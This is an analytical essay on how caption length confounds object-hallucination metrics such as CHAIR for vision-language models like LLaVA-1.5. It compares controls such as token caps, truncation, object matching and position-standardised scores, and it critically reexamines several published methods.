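A hallucination fix must also lower the score by reducing mistakes about the image, not just by shortening captions. Stopping LLaVA-1.5's captions early roughly halves both CHAIR scores, so any method that shortens captions will seem to reduce hallucination, regardless of its effect on attention. Researchers have several ways to control for caption length, which don't always produce the same result.

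### A shared token cap

The usual protocol comes from the evaluation of OPERA, a 2023 decoding method. Models describe 500 MSCOCO images twice, first with a limit of 512 new tokens and then with a limit of 64. Xing and colleagues adopted both limits to offset the influence of caption length.

A 512-token limit has little effect on length when captions average about 90 tokens. It stops the occasional caption that gets stuck in a loop, but methods that write 60 and 90 tokens will both finish long before the limit. A 64-token limit equalises length only if both methods would otherwise have written more, since it can't lengthen a caption that would have ended after 40 tokens. It also removes the part of the caption where most hallucinations occur.

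Using both limits is more informative than using either alone. With greedy decoding, any caption with an error under the lower limit also has one under the higher limit, so subtracting CHAIR_S at the lower limit from CHAIR_S at the higher limit gives the share of captions whose first error comes after token 64.

LLaVA encodes token positions in a way that tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. Xing and colleagues renumbered the image tokens in concentric squares, which brings them closer to the text, and trained a new model. They argue that longer responses contain more hallucination because the text gets further from the image, and that their method should reduce this.

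| Captions with | Baseline (%) | Concentric numbering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First error within 64 tokens | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| First error after 64 tokens | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| Any error (limit of 512) | 46.2 | 43.0 |

Average length was almost the same for both models (97.2 and 96.6 with the higher limit), so shorter captions can't explain the improvement. But 2.8 of the 3.2 points came from the first 64 tokens, although the argument about distance implies that most of the gain should come later. The total gain is also only about one standard error if we treat the two sets of captions as independent, though the comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both models described the same images.

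### Comparison with truncated captions

Another control is to cut the longer of two captions to the length of the shorter one before scoring them. If a method only stops greedy captions early, its captions are the beginnings of the baseline's captions, so truncation makes the two identical and the method gets no credit. But truncation discards the late text, so it can't show whether a method would make a long caption more accurate.

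In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) compared their method with truncation at several lengths. They suspected that LLaVA writes too much because its training captions describe details the model can't make out. Ordinary training lowers the probability of the end token wherever a training caption continues. Their method leaves the end token out of the calculation at those points, so training no longer discourages the model from stopping.

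For comparison, they either truncated each original caption or made the end token more likely during decoding. Both reduced hallucination but gave a worse balance between hallucination and recall than the new training. The advantage over simple early stopping may be small, though, judging by Lee's results from adding a constant to the end token's score. The table shows each change for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

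| | Average length | CHAIR_I (%) | CHAIR_S (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, new training | 100.6 → 76.2 | 15.4 → 11.3 | 50.0 → 36.8 | 77.1 → 74.3 |
| Lee, higher score for the end token | 89.7 → 66.5 | 14.4 → 10.6 | 47.2 → 34.6 | 80.5 → 76.4 |

CHAIR fell by nearly the same amount in both studies, and the new training preserved about one more point of recall. The studies used different image samples, so a difference that small may not mean much.

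Yue and colleagues also looked at which objects disappeared. In a version trained only on detailed captions, the new captions omitted 244 hallucinated objects and 93 real ones, so 72% of the omissions were improvements. But the average number of hallucinated objects per caption fell only from 0.90 to 0.63. If these figures come from the same 500 captions, that is a net reduction of 135, so the new captions must have introduced about 109 hallucinated objects and, by the same calculation, about 68 real ones.

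About 62% of the newly introduced objects were therefore hallucinated too. Objects that appear in only one of two captions of the same image seem to be mostly hallucinations, whichever caption they appear in. The 72% figure is therefore weaker evidence of the quality of the omissions than it appears.

Retraining also changes captions by chance. In a separate experiment with the original LLaVA, Yue and colleagues removed a random fifth of the training data. Average caption length rose from 57.8 to 68.9 and CHAIR_I fell from 13.8% to 11.8%, though removing data at random should not have made the model more accurate. All their results come from single runs, so a two-point improvement in CHAIR_I after retraining could easily be noise.

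### Matching the number of objects

Length matters to CHAIR mainly because longer captions name more objects, so it makes sense to match the number of objects directly. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *HallE-Control* that they couldn't sensibly compare models whose captions differed greatly in length. In their CHAIR test, InstructBLIP averaged 2.3 words and 0.8 objects per caption. They built a benchmark, CCEval, in which models describe each of 100 Visual Genome images in about 100 words, naming about nine objects. GPT-4 extracts the objects and checks them against the image's annotations.

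| Model | Objects per caption, CHAIR test | CHAIR_S (%) | Objects per caption, CCEval | CHAIR_S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.8 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 72 |
| LLaVA-7B | 3.7 | 24.1 | 9.2 | 72 |
| Shikra-7B | 7.5 | 59.1 | 9.1 | 83 |
| LLaVA-13B | 7.6 | 60.6 | 9.3 | 79 |

The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 59 points to 11. CCEval uses different images and labels objects differently, so length alone doesn't explain the higher scores. With only 100 images, each rate has a standard error of about four points, so the order of the four models on CCEval is not very reliable.

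Two models with the same average caption length can still write captions of different lengths for the same image. A stricter method is to count the objects in the caption that names fewer and score only that many in the other. Suppose the baseline names a woman, a table, a laptop, a cat, a chair and a cup that isn't in the image, while a modified model names only the woman, table, laptop and cat. If we score the first four objects in each caption, neither has an error, and the modified model gets no credit for stopping before the cup.

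Captions matched on word count can still differ in how many objects they name. Zhai and colleagues added a small layer to LLaVA-7B with an adjustable setting. At one end of its range, the layer steers the model towards objects that a separate recognition system could detect in the training images, and at the other it also allows guesses. Moving the setting from guesses to detectable objects lowered CHAIR_I from 26.6% to 20.9%. The captions grew from 109 to 134 words but named 8.0 objects instead of 9.7, a drop that word count alone would not have shown.

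The same benchmark gives one of the better-controlled results about vision. Zhai and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA with an input resolution of 224 or 336 pixels. At the higher resolution, CHAIR_I fell from 19.3% to 16.0% and CHAIR_S from 74% to 64%, while the numbers of objects (9.2 and 8.9) and words (113 and 109) per caption hardly changed. A model that receives more detail about small objects apparently makes fewer mistakes in captions of about the same length, as we would expect if some late hallucinations come from objects that are hard to recognise. The sample is again only 100 images, so I would want to see this repeated before relying on it.

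A curve that corrects for length, such as the one for LLaVA-1.5, can't replace matching caption lengths, because models trained on different data don't share a curve. When Zhai and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B on a much larger dataset, it wrote 297 words per caption and named 18 objects. Its CHAIR_I was 23.3%, slightly lower than the 25.3% of a version that wrote 110 words.

### Recall and F1 beside CHAIR

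Many papers don't match caption lengths and instead report recall or F1 alongside CHAIR. If a method lowers CHAIR by leaving things out, recall should fall. This check is useful and takes almost no extra work, but F1 may not drop when recall does, because higher precision can offset the loss.

Results from Zohrabi and colleagues show how. They had their detector mark suspected hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5's finished captions, and GPT-5 then deleted the marked objects. CHAIR_I fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while F1 stayed the same (75.1% and 75.2%). If we take precision to be one minus CHAIR_I, we can solve the F1 formula for recall:

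$$\text{recall} = \frac{F_1 \times \text{precision}}{2 \times \text{precision} - F_1}$$

This gives a recall of about 67% before editing and 62% after. The calculation is approximate because recall counts distinct objects and CHAIR_I counts mentions. But some loss was inevitable, since an editor that only deletes objects can't add real ones. A steady F1 means that higher precision offset the lower recall under F1's weighting of the two. It doesn't mean that the captions were as complete as before.

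### Standardising by position

We can also compare error rates within the same part of the caption. Divide captions into bands by token position and calculate the share of hallucinated mentions in each band. A method that only shortens captions will leave these rates unchanged. To get a single score, weight the method's rate $r_k$ in each band by the baseline's share of mentions $w_k$ in that band:

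$$\text{standardised CHAIR}_I = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

In this invented example, a method reduces errors only in the late band, and it also writes shorter captions:

| Band | Baseline rate | Baseline share of mentions | Method's rate | Method's share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4% | 1/3 | 4% | 50% |
| Middle | 8% | 1/3 | 8% | 35% |
| Late | 16% | 1/3 | 12% | 15% |
| Overall CHAIR_I | 9.3% | | 6.6% | |

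The raw score falls by 29%. With the baseline's shares, the method would score (4 + 8 + 12)/3, or 8.0%, a fall of only 14%. About half of the apparent improvement came from naming fewer objects late in the caption.

If we instead give the baseline the method's shares, the baseline scores 7.2%, and the method's 6.6% is a relative improvement of 8%. Both calculations are legitimate. The first estimates how much the method would help in captions as long as the baseline's, and the second estimates how much it helps in captions as short as its own. A paper should state which one it uses, since the results can differ this much.

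The bands have to be fixed token ranges, such as 1–30, 31–60 and 61 onward, rather than thirds of each caption. If the modified model writes long captions only for images that are easy for it, its late mentions will look accurate because of that selection, so it is safest to compare late mentions from the same images. If a method's captions never run past token 60, it has no late error rate to standardise.

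### Yes-or-no questions

A fix that helps a model recognise objects should also help it answer questions about whether an object is in the image, a task that caption length does not affect. On POPE, which consists of such questions, Yue and colleagues' training barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1, from 85.9% to 86.0%. This fits their account, because they meant the training to change when the model stops, not what it recognises.

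Xing and colleagues report that their model averaged 86.9% accuracy on MSCOCO images in the same benchmark, against 81.4% for the baseline. But they copied the baseline's score from another paper. Yue and colleagues measured 86.9% for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Zohrabi and colleagues measured 86.8%, so the whole gain may come from an unusually low baseline score.

They have better evidence that distance matters. They trained one version of LLaVA that numbered image tokens from top to bottom and another that numbered them from bottom to top, then pasted the same objects into different parts of an image and asked the models whether each object was present. Both versions did better when the object's tokens were closer to the question, which meant the lower part of the image for the first version and the upper part for the second. Distance evidently affects recognition, but the experiment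 doesn't show that it causes the errors late in a caption.

Performance on short questions also predicts hallucination in captions poorly. Of the four models Zhai and colleagues tested, Shikra did best on the most difficult version of POPE but had the highest hallucination rate on CCEval.

### A fix aimed at 32 attention heads

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) are unusually open about the problem of caption length. They ranked LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 attention heads by how much less attention each gave to the image for hallucinated objects than for real ones. They then switched off candidate heads one at a time and selected the 32 whose removal most changed the probability of hallucinated words.

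Their method trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes only these heads, to favor human captions from MSCOCO over the model's own hallucinated ones. A controller then lowers the scores of object words whenever the 32 heads give the image less than 8% of their attention.

On 400 images, CHAIR_S fell from 37.0% to 23.0% and CHAIR_I from 15.6% to 9.6%. But captions shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6, and recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Sandhu and colleagues attribute much of the shortening to the human captions, which are shorter than LLaVA's. They repeated the comparison with three token limits:

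| Token limit | Words per caption | CHAIR_I (%) | CHAIR_S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 → 27.9 | 10.7 → 9.1 | 28.0 → 21.5 |
| 80 | 60.8 → 29.6 | 13.8 → 9.6 | 36.5 → 23.0 |
| 128 | 84.2 → 43.7 | 17.9 → 9.2 | 51.3 → 21.5 |

Under the 64-token limit, the improvement in CHAIR_S shrinks from 14 points to 6.5, and the baseline's captions are still almost twice as long. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that the limit doesn't fully match caption lengths and call a fully matched evaluation with human judges the most important missing control.

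They also point out that the relative improvement grows from 23% to 58% as the limit rises, and take this as a sign that the baseline drifts away from the image while their method doesn't. A method that merely stopped early would produce the same pattern, because raising the limit lets the baseline write more and make more errors but has little effect on captions that end well before the limit.

The table has other oddities. The baseline averaged 84.2 words with a limit of 128 tokens, so the 61.1 words it averaged in the main comparison can't be its natural length. The main comparison probably had a limit of about 80 tokens, since the method's scores there are identical to those in the 80-token row. When the limit rose from 80 to 128 tokens, captions from the adapter on its own grew from 27.6 to 45.0 words, but their CHAIR_S fell from 26.5% to 22.3%. Raising the limit should never reduce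 CHAIR_S with greedy decoding, so something else must have changed between these runs.

There is no matched comparison, but Lee's early-stopping results give a rough idea of what one might show. Interpolating between them suggests that LLaVA-1.5-7B would have a CHAIR_S of about 25% if stopped early enough to reduce recall to 70%. Sandhu and colleagues' method has 23.0% at that recall. The images and scoring differ, but it isn't clear that the method does much better than stopping the caption earlier. The method names more real objects per word, so if the baseline's first two sentences are as accurate as Han and colleagues found, a comparison at equal word count would probably favor it less than one at equal recall.

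Sandhu and colleagues also trained an adapter on 32 randomly chosen heads from the same layers. On 200 other images, this adapter had a CHAIR_S of 40.0%, about the same as the baseline, while the adapter on the selected heads had 10.0%. The choice of heads matters, but the paper doesn't give caption lengths for this test, and the selected heads may be the ones through which the adapter can learn to shorten captions.

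The controller on its own comes closest to a length-matched test, because it left captions at 62.1 words. It reduced CHAIR_S from 37.0% to 31.0%, but the fall in CHAIR_I (15.6% to 14.1%) could easily be due to chance. With a 128-token limit, CHAIR_S fell by only two points. These small gains may not come from better use of the image, because the image's share of attention falls as a caption grows, so the controller will penalise late object words more often than early ones, whether or not the objects are in the image.

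### Raising attention to the image

Liu and colleagues developed a method called PAI that amplifies attention to image tokens in every head. Zohrabi and colleagues ran it themselves on three models from 2023. These are their results with greedy decoding:

| Model | CHAIR_I (%) | CHAIR_S (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.2 → 9.1 | 51.6 → 34.5 | 75.1 → 76.0 |
| Shikra | 15.9 → 13.9 | 53.0 → 49.9 | 72.4 → 74.7 |
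| MiniGPT-4 | 9.8 → 9.3 | 30.6 → 29.3 | 69.4 → 68.6 |

Omission is unlikely to explain all of PAI's improvement on LLaVA-1.5. By the same calculation as before, PAI lowers recall by about two points, whereas Lee's early stopping would lower it by about seven for a similar fall in CHAIR_S. PAI therefore seems to make LLaVA's captions more accurate, at least with greedy decoding. When Zohrabi and colleagues used random sampling, the improvement was smaller (53.0% to 42.0%) and F1 fell by two points.

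The results for the other two models are much weaker. With beam search, PAI even raised Shikra's CHAIR_S from 44.2% to 48.0%. If too little attention to the image were a general cause of hallucination, the benefits would probably be more consistent. The results could also be weak because the method's settings suit LLaVA better than the other models.

In a separate test, Zohrabi and colleagues compared 500 LLaVA-1.5 captions written with and without an attention intervention, which they don't name. They measured repetition instead of hallucination:

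| | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per caption | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Distinct tokens per caption | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| Redundant two-token sequences | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Longest repeated passage, in tokens | 3.2 | 7.0 |

So an attention intervention doesn't have to shorten captions. But the additional text was largely repetition, and in the worst example the model wrote "rice pilaf with rice" over and over. Such repetition lengthens a caption without naming new objects, so the caption has fewer chances to include a hallucinated object than its length suggests. Repeating a real object also lowers CHAIR_I directly. Counting distinct objects would reveal the repetition that matching token counts would miss.

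Yue and colleagues' work suggests why the captions got longer. They measured how likely LLaVA-1.5 was to end its caption after each sentence. The model became more likely to stop when they added noise to the image, and less likely when they added a second, unrelated image or hid the first 30 tokens of the caption. It apparently compares the text it has written with the image. Strengthening the image's influence may therefore lengthen captions, and weakening it may shorten them, so length is a mediator that attention methods are likely to affect.

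Even if CHAIR fell while caption length and recall stayed equal, that wouldn't show that weak attention to the image had caused the errors. EAZY, another method in Zohrabi and colleagues' comparison, finds the image tokens behind suspected hallucinations and sets them to zero. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S to 38.8%, according to its own paper. EAZY deletes some image tokens and the other method amplifies them, yet both reduce hallucination. If these results proved the theories behind both methods, the model would be attending to the image both too little and too much.

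A method by Jiang and colleagues, who introduced SVAR, strengthens the image regions that several heads attend to. Its published CHAIR_S is 25.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 23.8% for Shikra, with an F1 at least as high as Zohrabi and colleagues' baselines. It lowers Shikra's CHAIR_S far more than PAI does. The figures come from different image samples, but they suggest that where the heads attend matters more than how much total attention they give the image.

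Deleting suspected hallucinations from the finished captions doesn't change the model's attention, yet it reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S to 17.6%, lower than any of these attention methods did. The size of the reduction evidently doesn't show whether a method has found the cause. Deletion also worked on the newer models, reducing CHAIR_S from 24.8% to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL and from 31.6% to 16.6% for InternVL3.5 with no loss of F1. Zohrabi and colleagues' tables include no attention intervention for either newer model.

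PAI amplifies attention from the first word onwards, so its overall score can't test the attention-decay hypothesis, which concerns late errors. To test it, researchers could let the model write the first 60 tokens normally, then compare error rates for newly named objects at the same later positions with and without amplification. The first 60 tokens would be identical in both captions, so any difference in error rates for the next few objects could not come from caption length or the preceding text.
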